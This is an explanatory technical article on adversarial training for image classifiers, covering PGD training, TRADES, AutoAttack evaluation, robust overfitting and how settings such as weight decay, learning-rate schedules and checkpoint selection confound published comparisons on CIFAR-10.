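# How hyperparameters and implementation details change adversarial training results

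## How adversarial training works and how its success is measured

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to withstand small malicious changes to its inputs. At each training step, an algorithm looks for changes that make the network misclassify the current images, and the network then learns from the altered images with their correct labels. Researchers have published many variants since 2017, often claiming accuracy gains of a few percentage points. The scores also depend on choices that have little to do with the variant, such as how long training runs or how strongly the optimiser pulls the network's weights towards zero. Researchers began to measure this dependence seriously around 2020.

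### Images, attacker and networks

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Take an image $x$ with correct label $y$, and a classifier $f$ that gives each class a score. A perturbation $\delta$ succeeds if

$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \delta \in \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of changes open to the attacker. The second condition matters because anyone can fool a classifier by swapping the photograph for a different one. A threat model states what $\Delta$ contains and what the attacker knows.

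Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255. The usual threat model lets the attacker change each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range. This is written as an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\epsilon = 8/255$, where the values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and $\ell_\infty$ means that only the largest single change counts, however many pixels change. The attacker is "white-box", meaning that he knows the whole network, including its weights. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) took this limit from earlier work for *RobustBench*, the public leaderboard for this kind of robustness. The earlier work had chosen it so that the true label should stay the same. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues concede that resisting such small changes is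 necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

Adversarial training experiments often use residual networks and wide residual networks. In a residual network, each block adds a correction to its input, $x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l, W_l)$, where $W_l$ are the block's weights. ResNet-18 has 18 layers and is small enough for experiments that need many training runs. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) kept this design and multiplied the number of feature channels in each layer by a factor $k$. WRN-n-k denotes a network with n convolutional layers and width factor k, so WRN-34-10 has 34 layers and ten times the original width. The number of weights grows with the square of k. A WRN-28-10 has about 36 million weights, and the WRN-70-16 that set records in 2020 has 267 million.

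### The min-max objective and the PGD attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $L$ is the classification loss, normally cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The inner maximization is an attack on the current network. The outer minimization is ordinary training, except that the loss is computed on the attacked images.

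Solving the inner problem exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, so everyone approximates it. The usual tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random permitted perturbation and repeats one update:

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}\left(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x} L,\; -\epsilon,\; \epsilon\right).$$

The gradient gives the direction to move each colour value to raise the loss. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full step size $\alpha$. The projection then moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge. For this threat model the projection is clipping, and Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) write it that way in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*.

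Suppose one colour value in an image is 120, the attacker may move it anywhere between 112 and 128, and the random start puts it at 125. The step size is 2/255, or 2 levels.

- In the first step the gradient is positive and the value rises to 127.
- In the second the gradient is still positive. The value would reach 129, which is 9 levels from the original, so the projection sets it to 128.
- In the third the gradient has turned negative, because the other pixels have moved too and the network now responds differently to this one. The value falls to 126.

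The same thing happens to all 3,072 colour values of the image at once. With ten steps, a value can move up to 20 levels, more than the 16 between the two edges, so it can reach either edge from any starting point. Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2 levels, a total of 14, which is just short of the full distance.

### One training update

In PGD training, the plain form of adversarial training, each update begins by drawing a batch of images, commonly 128, and applying random crops and flips. The program then holds the weights fixed and runs PGD on every image in the batch. It computes the cross-entropy loss on the attacked images, takes the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and moves the weights a small distance against it. Because the weights have changed, the attack has to start afresh on the next batch. With ten attack steps, each update needs about eleven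 forward and backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training.

The weight update treats the perturbation as a constant, although the perturbation depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justify this shortcut with Danskin's theorem, which says that under certain smoothness conditions, the gradient at a maximiser of the inner problem is also a valid gradient for the outer problem. These conditions do not quite hold, because common network layers are not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maximisers. In their experiments, the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily, which is their evidence that the shortcut works.

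### TRADES and the role of beta

The best-known alternative objective comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They start from an identity. An image counts towards the robust error either because the network misclassifies it unaltered, or because the network classifies it correctly but it lies so close to the decision boundary that a permitted change pushes it across. TRADES, their method, gives each part its own term:

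$$L(f(x), y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\delta\in\Delta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalises predictions that change under attack, without using the label. It measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how far two probability distributions differ. The training attack looks for the perturbation that moves the prediction furthest from the clean prediction, whereas PGD training looks for the one that most raises the loss on the true label. The divergence has zero gradient at the clean image, so the attack has to start from a copy of the image with a little random noise added.

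Beta sets the price of inconsistency. At zero the method is ordinary training. If beta is enormous the cheapest solution is a network that gives every image the same answer, which no attacker can change and nobody can use. Zhang and colleagues (who write beta as $1/\lambda$) measured the range between on a ResNet-18, with a limit of 0.031, a rounding of 8/255:

| Beta | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under 20-step PGD (%) |
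|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

Raising the TRADES beta from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by another 6 points and reduced clean accuracy by another 5. On the larger WRN-34-10, a beta of 1 gave 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% robust accuracy under the same attack, while a beta of 6 gave 84.92% and 56.61%. It is therefore hard to interpret a TRADES score without knowing its beta, or a robust accuracy without knowing the clean accuracy.

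Nearly all of these methods lose some accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture. The robust CIFAR-10 networks classified 82 to 94% of clean images correctly, substantially fewer than their ordinary counterparts.

### Why a weak attack flatters a network

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly, which is easy to measure. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. There are too many perturbations to test them all, so robust accuracy is measured with an attack, which searches for a perturbation that makes the network misclassify the image. Finding one proves that the image is vulnerable, but an attack that finds none may have missed one that exists. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value,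 and a stronger attack can only tighten that bound.

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of the full permitted size, 50.0% under seven-step PGD, and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Accuracy varied by 10 points across the three attacks even though the weights were the same, so a robust accuracy figure means little unless the attack is reported with it.

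More attack steps may not help against gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks fail because the gradients carry no useful information, although adversarial examples still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masking. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. They judged that PGD training, which was also among the nine, did not rely on masking. They also listed symptoms of masking that remain useful: a one-step attack beats a multi-step one, an attack without access to gradients beats one that has them, or the network still resists an attack that may change the image without limit.

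The scale of a network's outputs can be enough to cause masking. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that when a network gives the correct class a probability very near 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, so PGD has no gradient to follow. They took a network by Atzmon and colleagues whose gradient rounded to zero for almost every colour value, and divided its raw class scores by a constant. This left the network's decisions unchanged, but PGD worked far better.

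Weak attacks can also make adversarially trained models look more robust than they are. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained a WRN-70-16 with MART, an objective that treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones. The model reached 71.08% accuracy under twenty-step PGD, which would have looked like a large advance on its own, but only 60.63% under a stronger set of attacks.

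### What AutoAttack contains

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that the person testing a defence would have nothing to tune. It is a fixed ensemble of four attacks:

1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps. It begins with a step of twice the permitted limit and halves the step whenever progress stalls, restarting from the best point so far.
2. Auto-PGD on a different loss, aimed in turn at each of nine wrong classes.
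3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the decision, again for nine target classes.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 queries per image, and keeps those that help.

The loss in the second attack deals with the scaling problem. In its basic form, before the adaptation to target classes, it is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

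where $z$ are the raw class scores and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_3$ mark the largest and third largest. The numerator is the correct class's lead over its best rival. If someone multiplies all the scores by a thousand, the ratio stays where it was.

The attacks run in sequence, each on the images that survived the previous ones, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. On a conventional adversarially trained network, the ensemble lowers accuracy only slightly more than its best member does. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of between 44.28% and 44.75% under each of the three gradient-based attacks and 44.04% under all four together. Using different attacks matters more for unusual defences. Against a 2020 defence by Xiao and colleagues, FAB found no adversarial examples and left accuracy at 79.28%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%.

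Croce and Hein ran the attack ensemble on 49 published networks without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one network, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them. It fell from 56.43% to 53.08% for TRADES and from 31.4% to zero for a defence by Pang and colleagues.

AutoAttack was proposed as a minimum test, and it gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. RobustBench therefore lists results from any stronger attack in a separate column. It also excludes networks with zero gradients, random components or an internal optimisation loop, because no standard test is reliable for them. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still uses AutoAttack, along with ResNet-18, WRN-34-10 and the 8/255 limit. Scores have changed much more than the test has, and those of ten leaderboard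 networks in *Auto-ART* (2026) range from 43.21% to 70.69%.

### The method and the settings

An adversarial training method consists of an objective and the attack that approximates its inner maximum. Names such as "PGD training" and "TRADES with beta of 6" identify methods in this sense, but they do not specify everything needed to train a network.

Gowal and colleagues' baseline illustrates what else researchers have to choose. They trained a WRN-28-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) in batches of 128, using stochastic gradient descent with momentum. The learning rate, which scales each weight update, started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold halfway through training and again at three quarters. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, had a coefficient of 0.0005. They trained two networks for each configuration, saved the weights that did best against forty-step PGD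 on 1,024 held-out images, and reported the better of the two networks. All of these are settings, as are the activation function, the data augmentation and the random seed. The number and size of the attack steps are nominally part of the attack, but researchers vary them freely under the same method name, so they are in effect settings too.

The min-max formula does not specify any of these values, and changing them can affect robust accuracy as much as switching to a different method.

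## Why published scores of training methods are hard to compare

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD with plain PGD training. In 2020, Rice and colleagues used the same method and reached 56.8% under ten-step PGD, about level with the published score of TRADES. They attributed the improvement to early stopping, which meant keeping the weights from shortly after the first drop in the learning rate, when robust accuracy peaked, instead of the final weights.

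Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, found that early stopping alone could not explain how PGD training had caught up with TRADES, because the TRADES code also stops early, one epoch after its learning rate drops. Even without early stopping, Rice and colleagues' version of PGD training beat the 2017 network, finishing at 48.6% robust accuracy, although the comparison is rough because the attacks had different numbers of steps. Rice and colleagues' released network is twice as wide as the 2017 network and scores 53.42% under AutoAttack, 9 points higher.

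Pang and colleagues went through the code and found three differences between the TRADES implementation and that of Rice and colleagues.

| Setting | TRADES | Rice and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
| Starting noise of the training attack | Gaussian, close to the original image | Uniform over the whole permitted range |
| Batch normalisation during the attack | Eval mode | Train mode |

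Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and variance. In train mode it computes these from the current batch, and in eval mode it uses running averages recorded earlier.

Pang and colleagues estimate that such differences together change robust accuracy by about 5 points. Most of this seems to come from weight decay. Raising the coefficient from 0.0002 to 0.0005 in PGD training of a WRN-34-10 increased accuracy under ten-step PGD from 52.08% to 56.60%. Switching batch normalisation to eval mode then changed this accuracy by only about half a point. They did not vary the starting noise by itself.

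### The settings of 21 methods

Pang and colleagues collected the CIFAR-10 settings of 21 adversarial training methods published between 2018 and 2020, from the papers or from the code where necessary.

| Setting | Lowest | Highest | Most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.1 (14 methods) |
| Epochs | 30 | 300 | 200 (8 methods) |
| Batch size | 32 | 256 | 128 (11 methods) |
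| Weight decay | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 (9 methods) |

Of the 21 methods, only the original PGD training and two later methods that kept its values agree on every setting in the survey. Eight methods used a weight decay of 0.0005 and four used 0.0001. Pang and colleagues suspect that 0.0002 became popular because Mądry and colleagues had used it. If so, many teams adopted the value without checking whether it suited their method or had suited PGD training.

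The ranges also don't show the combined effect of the settings. The 21 methods include both 30 epochs in batches of 128 and 200 epochs in batches of 50. With 50,000 training images, the first combination comes to about 12,000 weight updates and the second to 200,000. Two methods stopped training early, two others cut the training attack short on some images, and a few started with a lower learning rate or a smaller perturbation limit and raised it gradually. The survey does not cover batch-normalisation mode or starting noise, so the real variation is larger.

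A leaderboard that tests released networks ranks each method together with the settings its inventors used. Pang and colleagues warn that this can underrate good methods as well as overrate weak ones, since an effective objective will look ineffective if it is trained with a poor weight decay.

### What a measured gap consists of

A confound is a difference between two experiments, other than the method being tested, that could cause the difference in their results. If one team trains TRADES with a weight decay of 0.0002 and compares it with PGD training at 0.0005, weight decay is a confound. Using the same weight decay for both methods removes the confound, but there may still be an interaction, meaning that the advantage of one method over the other depends on the value they share.

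Let $S(m,h)$ be the average robust accuracy of method $m$ with settings $h$, over many random seeds and under one fixed attack. Suppose a paper compares a baseline $A$, trained with settings $a$, with a new method $B$, trained with settings $b$. The reported scores are $R_A$ and $R_B$. The measured gap is then

$$
\begin{aligned}
R_B - R_A ={}& \underbrace{S(B,a)-S(A,a)}_{\text{method effect}} + \underbrace{S(A,b)-S(A,a)}_{\text{settings effect}} \\
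&+ \underbrace{[S(B,b)-S(B,a)]-[S(A,b)-S(A,a)]}_{\text{interaction}} + \underbrace{e_B-e_A}_{\text{selection and noise}}
\end{aligned}
$$

The method effect is the gain from changing the method while keeping the baseline's settings. The settings effect is what the baseline would gain from the new method's settings. The interaction is the difference between the two methods' gains from that change of settings.

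The last term covers everything that moves a reported score away from its average, including a lucky seed and choosing the best of several results. If scores follow a normal distribution, the better of two runs averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the checkpoint on the test images can also inflate a score, though the effect was small in one experiment by Rice and colleagues. The checkpoint with the best test score had a robust accuracy of 53.3%, and the one chosen using 1,000 held-out images had 53.1%.

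The formula applies only when both scores come from the same attack, and even two implementations of PGD can differ. Rice and colleagues' PGD-trained network beat the published TRADES score by 1.1 points under the TRADES paper's attack, and beat the TRADES network by 1.8 points under their own, slightly stronger implementation.

### A two-by-two example

Pang and colleagues trained both methods at both weight decays, so most of these terms can be measured from their results. The scores below are for a WRN-34-10 with ReLU activations (which set negative values to zero), train-mode batch normalisation and a limit of 8/255. According to the study's code page, *Bag of Tricks for AT*, the TRADES runs used the same schedule as the PGD runs, with 110 epochs and learning-rate drops at epochs 100 and 105.

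| Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 | Gain from higher weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 48.72 | 52.19 | 3.47 |
| TRADES | 50.94 | 53.83 | 2.89 |
| Lead of TRADES | 2.22 | 1.64 | |

TRADES scores higher than PGD training in both columns. But if a paper compares PGD training at a weight decay of 0.0005 with TRADES at 0.0002, TRADES appears to lose by 1.25 points. This total combines a method effect of +1.64, a settings effect of −3.47 and an interaction of +0.58, which is positive because the lower weight decay hurts TRADES less than PGD training. If TRADES alone gets the better weight decay, it appears to win by 5.11 points (2.22 + 3.47 − 0.58). An honest experimenter could therefore report either a small loss or a gain large enough to publish, depending on which weight decay each method uses.

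Pang and colleagues point out in their conference slides that the 2020 comparison had the first of these mismatches, with a weight decay of 0.0005 for PGD training and 0.0002 for TRADES. In their own experiment, the same mismatch puts PGD training 2.0 points ahead under a ten-step PGD attack. Rice and colleagues measured a slightly smaller lead of 1.1 to 1.8 points, so weight decay could account for the entire difference. This table alone is not enough to settle the separate dispute over whether TRADES is better when both methods have good settings.

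The interaction is less certain than the method effect. Pang and colleagues repeated two TRADES configurations with five seeds each and found standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.24 points. An interaction combines four scores, so its standard deviation is twice that of a single run, or roughly 0.2 to 0.5 points if PGD training varies as much as TRADES. The estimated interaction of 0.58 points could therefore be mostly noise. But the wider WRN-34-20 shows the same pattern. There, the higher weight decay added 4.23 points to PGD training and 3.04 to TRADES, which reduced the lead of TRADES from 2.15 points to 0.96.

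Even when both methods use the same weight decay, the size of TRADES's lead over PGD training depends on the attack. At a weight decay of 0.0005 on the WRN-34-10, TRADES leads by 1.64 points under AutoAttack but only 0.81 under ten-step PGD. Its clean accuracy is also lower, at 84.04% against 86.07%, so part of the lead may come from the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, which TRADES sets with its beta parameter.

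Copying a baseline score from an earlier paper introduces further differences. The released TRADES network scores 53.08% under AutoAttack. When Pang and colleagues retrained it with the original perturbation limit, weight decay and eval-mode batch normalisation, they got 51.85%. With a weight decay of 0.0005, their average was 54.28%. The higher weight decay therefore seems to add 1.2 points compared with the released network, but 2.4 compared with the retrained one. They describe weight decay as the only change from the original TRADES, but their code page also lists the training length, which was 110 epochs instead of 76. The longer schedule may explain why the retrained network did worse than the released one, though a single run is not enough to confirm this.

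### Matched settings and matched tuning

Two common ways to make a comparison fairer are matched settings, where every method uses the same hyperparameters, and matched tuning, where each method uses its own best hyperparameters, found with equal search effort. When the method and the hyperparameters do not interact, the same settings are best for every method, and the two designs give the same result.

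*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) describes a "crisis of comparability" in fast adversarial training, which replaces the multi-step training attack with one that needs less computation, usually a single step. Published results in this area still differ in architecture, training length and the use of generated images, six years after the survey by Pang and colleagues. Pan and Yao reimplemented more than twenty methods in one codebase and trained them on CIFAR-10 with the same ResNet-18, 100-epoch schedule and weight decay of 0.0005, using three seeds each. They also applied weight averaging, which evaluates a running average of the weights instead of the latest ones, and label smoothing, which moves some of the target probability from the correct class to the others.

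A later revision of *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tests its own method by changing only the attack step in the benchmark's code for single-step training, so any difference beyond noise must come from that step, at least under this recipe.

Pan and Yao argue that weight averaging and label smoothing give no method an advantage because every method receives them. That would follow if every method benefited equally, but if these techniques interact with the training method, some methods benefit more than others. Their comparison also depends on the choice of baseline. Their table lists PGD training twice, at 44.33% under AutoAttack without weight averaging and at 50.49% with it. Fifteen of the 19 other methods score higher than the version without averaging, and none scores higher than the version with it. Their conclusion that good single-step methods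 can surpass PGD training on CIFAR-10 therefore holds only against the weaker version, although several come within one percentage point of the stronger version in less than half the training time.

Using the same settings for every method can also put some at a disadvantage unrelated to their merits. Pang and colleagues compared activation functions, the nonlinear functions applied inside a network. A weight decay of 0.0005 gave much worse results with ELU, CELU, SELU and tanh, so they used 0.00005 for those four. Had they used the same value for all the functions, the ranking would have measured how well each one works with that weight decay. A benchmark whose settings come from years of experience with PGD training may be similarly unfair to a new objective that needs different settings.

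Matched tuning avoids this problem but needs a definition of equal effort. Suppose each method gets six training runs. For PGD training, that covers every combination of three weight decays and two learning rates. TRADES also has the hyperparameter beta, and trying five values of it makes 30 combinations, so six runs cover only a fifth of them. TRADES may then score lower because nobody tried its best setting. If TRADES gets all 30 runs, the two searches are equally thorough, but TRADES has five times as many runs and therefore five times as many chances of a lucky result.

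The range of values searched also affects the comparison. In the two-by-two example, suppose a team tried only weight decays up to 0.0002 for both methods. If both did best at 0.0002, the team would have reported a lead of at least 2.22 points for TRADES, despite treating the methods equally. At 0.0005, the lead is 1.64 points. These two figures are not enough to determine the lead if both methods were tuned over a wider range.

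Researchers often reuse the original authors' hyperparameters for some baseline runs and tune them for others. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a fast training method, reuses them on established datasets and tunes them on unfamiliar ones. For many baselines, the search took at least as long as the search for the new method. When a change helped every method on a dataset, the paper applied it to all of them. It did no further tuning on TissueMNIST, a medical dataset.

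*SORA* also objects to too much tuning. Fast adversarial training is meant to save computation, and if a method needs a long search before it works, one might as well use PGD training. A table of tuned scores doesn't show how long the search took, so two methods can have the same robust accuracy in the table even though one reached it on the first attempt and the other needed thirty training runs.

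## Early stopping, learning-rate schedules and weight averaging

An adversarially trained image classifier becomes less robust if it is trained for too long, whereas an ordinary classifier's test accuracy usually levels off. Rice and colleagues ran PGD training on a WRN-28-10 for 200 epochs, starting at a learning rate of 0.1 and dropping it tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust error (100% minus robust accuracy) under ten-step PGD reached its lowest value, 43.2%, shortly after the first learning-rate drop. It then rose to an average of 51.4% over the last five epochs, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting.

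The network's clean accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6% over the same period, so a researcher who watched only training loss and clean test accuracy would have seen steady progress.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, also measured an 8.2-point decline in a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack. Their final network resisted the attack on 89.3% of training images and 37.2% of test images.

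### Where robust overfitting occurs

Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (images like CIFAR-10's, in 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). They limited perturbations to 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Best accuracy under PGD (%) | Final accuracy under PGD (%) | Clean accuracy at the best checkpoint (%) | Final clean accuracy (%) |
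|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0 | 54.4 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| ImageNet | 37.3 | 14.5 | 63.0 | 49.5 |

The ImageNet result is harder to interpret because training continued from a released network instead of starting afresh, and the final robust accuracy varied between epochs with a standard deviation of 8.9 points. Clean accuracy fell too, so this run seems to have been unstable as well as overfitted. On the other three datasets, robust accuracy declined less when the attack was limited by the Euclidean length of the whole change to an image. It fell by 1.2 points on SVHN, 2.7 on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 on CIFAR-100.

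TRADES also overfits. When Rice and colleagues ran its code to convergence, robust error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6% at the end. (Their full results table gives the best error as 45.0%, which would make the increase 5.6 points instead of 6.5.) The released TRADES code stops just after its learning rate drops. When they ran its schedule for the full 100 epochs, the checkpoint from that point was the most robust, so the published score already had the full benefit of early stopping. Later experiments cast doubt on their claim that early-stopped PGD training matches TRADES.

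One-step training also suffers from robust overfitting, with accuracy under PGD falling from 46.3% to 40.2%. This is separate from catastrophic overfitting, which a multi-step attack on the training images would reveal, because robust overfitting shows up only on images the network has not trained on.

### Choosing the checkpoint

Early stopping requires a rule for choosing which weights to keep. For their main CIFAR-10 result, Rice and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on the test set. In a ResNet-18 experiment, they also held out 1,000 training images. The checkpoint chosen using those images had a robust error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the one chosen using the test set.

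Selecting a checkpoint on test data is wrong in principle, even though the difference here was only 0.2 points. A test score should estimate accuracy on images that played no part in producing the network. Every measured score includes some chance error, and the highest of many scores is more likely than the others to be an overestimate. With 10,000 test images and a robust accuracy near 53%, the standard error is about 0.5 points. Neighbouring checkpoints succeed and fail on mostly the same images, so they share most of this error, which is probably why the bias was small.

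If two checkpoints have similar accuracy but disagree on a fraction $d$ of images, the standard error of their measured difference is roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $n$ validation images. With 1,000 images and 5% disagreement, the standard error is 0.7 points, so a validation set of this size is enough to avoid a decline of 8 points but too small to rank two checkpoints half a point apart.

Selecting checkpoints with a weak attack can favour those with masked gradients, so Gowal and colleagues recommend using a strong attack on the validation images. Stopping at a fixed epoch cannot replace validation because the best epoch varies. Gowal and colleagues found the most robust weights shortly after the second learning-rate drop, whereas Rice and colleagues found them shortly after the first, although both teams trained for 200 epochs and dropped the rate at the same points.

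Checkpoint selection can also change how methods rank. Stutz and colleagues compared 19 variants of adversarial training, including their PGD baseline, both at the end of training and with early stopping. They chose checkpoints on 500 test images and measured accuracy under AutoAttack on 1,000 others. Among the 18 variants without extra images, accuracy ranged from 37.2% to 46.4% at the end of training and from 42.2% to 47.0% with early stopping, so the spread fell from 9.2 points to 4.8. Weight averaging ranked 14th of all 19 variants at the end of training and second with early stopping. A comparison of final weights therefore partly measures how well each method resists overfitting, and a researcher can get most of that benefit just by keeping an earlier checkpoint.

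### Learning-rate schedules

The decline in the first experiment began soon after a learning-rate drop, so lowering the rate more gradually might prevent it. Rice and colleagues tried five schedules on a ResNet-18. The last column, calculated from their descriptions, gives the epoch at which the rate falls to 0.01.

| Schedule | Learning rate over training | Falls to 0.01 at epoch |
|---|---|---|
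| Piecewise | 0.1, then divided by 10 at epochs 100 and 150 of 200 | 100 |
| Linear | 0.1 until epoch 100, a straight line down to 0.01 at epoch 150, then constant until 200 | 150 |
| Multiple steps | 0.1, reduced by 0.01 every 50 epochs, for 500 epochs | 450 |
| Cosine | Half a cosine wave from 0.1 to 0 over 200 epochs | 159 |
| Cyclic | A straight line from 0 up to 0.2 at epoch 80, then down to 0 at epoch 200 | 194 |

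The cyclic schedule has only one cycle, and other papers call the same shape "one-cycle". The cosine rate after $t$ of $T$ epochs is

$$\eta_t = \frac{\eta_0}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right),$$

which starts slowly, falls fastest in the middle and flattens out towards zero.

All five schedules led to robust overfitting. The smoother schedules gave smoother curves, but none had a best checkpoint as good as the piecewise schedule's. With the cyclic schedule, the best checkpoint came near the end of training, which is consistent with its learning rate becoming small only late. Stretching the cycle to 300 epochs made both the best and the final network worse.

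On SVHN, where training started at a learning rate of 0.01, overfitting began before the rate was first lowered. Rice and colleagues suggest that the starting rate was already low enough for overfitting to occur. If so, training for a long time at a low rate causes overfitting, and the drop matters because it makes the rate low enough.

A short cyclic schedule can avoid overfitting. In one-step training, a 50-epoch run with a peak learning rate of 0.2 ended at 46.8% accuracy under PGD, about the same as the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run with a piecewise schedule. The network underfitted with fewer epochs and overfitted with more. The researcher therefore has to choose the training length instead of the checkpoint, and this choice also needs validation images.

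Rice and colleagues also tuned the piecewise schedule. Making the first drop between epochs 60 and 90 instead of at epoch 100 reduced the best accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points. The size of the learning rate mattered more. Starting at 0.5 instead of 0.1 reduced the best accuracy by 4.3 points, and dropping to 0.05 instead of 0.01 reduced it by 2.6. Dropping to 0.006 raised it by 0.7, though these are best scores on the test set and the smaller differences may be noise.

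Gowal and colleagues found a larger advantage for the piecewise schedule. They trained a WRN-28-10 and tested it with a combination of AutoAttack's two gradient attacks and MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at each wrong class in turn. Accuracy under attack was 50.80% with the piecewise schedule, 47.49% with cosine, and 47.73% with an exponential schedule, which lowers the rate by the same factor every five epochs. When they added 500,000 extra images, the advantage over cosine shrank from 3.3 points to 0.5. With a WRN-70-16, extra images and weight averaging, cosine was ahead by 0.24 points. The piecewise schedule had been tuned for this kind of network for years, and they acknowledge that better versions of the other schedules may exist.

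The cyclic schedule also did better in the experiments of Stutz and colleagues, where it ended at 46.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, with no decline from its best checkpoint. Their early-stopped PGD baseline, which used a piecewise schedule, reached 45.4%. The one-point difference is within the noise for 1,000 test images, so this result shows only that a cyclic schedule can match the early-stopped baseline.

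Training length matters even with good checkpoint selection. With the piecewise schedule, Gowal and colleagues measured 47.25% after 50 epochs, 49.89% after 100, 50.80% after 200 and 50.16% after 400. A method trained for 50 epochs is therefore at a disadvantage of about 3.5 points against one trained for 200, whatever their objectives.

### Warm-up and a standard-training start

Some methods make the first epochs easier. Learning-rate warm-up raises the rate gradually from zero to its normal starting value. Perturbation warm-up does the same with the maximum perturbation size, so the network trains on weaker attacks first. Pang and colleagues tested each on a ResNet-18, with warm-up periods of 10, 15 and 20 epochs.

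| Training | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|
| No warm-up | 48.51 |
| Learning-rate warm-up | 48.12 to 48.37 |
| Perturbation warm-up | 48.17 to 48.48 |

All six runs with warm-up scored lower than the one without, but by less than 0.4 points, which could be noise. Accuracy under ten-step PGD changed by 0.3 points at most. This is good evidence that warm-up does not help PGD training with a piecewise schedule. It doesn't rule out a benefit for one-step training, where earlier work found that the one-cycle schedule, which includes warm-up, was important.

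Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, went further by removing the attack from the first 20 of 100 epochs. They hypothesize that ordinary training gives the network useful features, which adversarial training can then make robust more quickly than if it started from random weights. They claim comparable or better robustness and higher clean accuracy with less computation.

On CIFAR-10, the method scored 36.21% under AutoAttack and the PGD-training baseline scored 36.23%. The method's clean accuracy was higher, at 72.97% against 70.16%, and training took about 17% less time. The time saving is plausible because an epoch without attacks takes far less computation. A second table gives slightly different scores for the same comparison, with gains of 0.45 points under AutoAttack and 1.7 points in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100 and the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, the method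 scored 0.4 and 2.3 points below the baseline under AutoAttack, so the results do not support a general gain in robustness.

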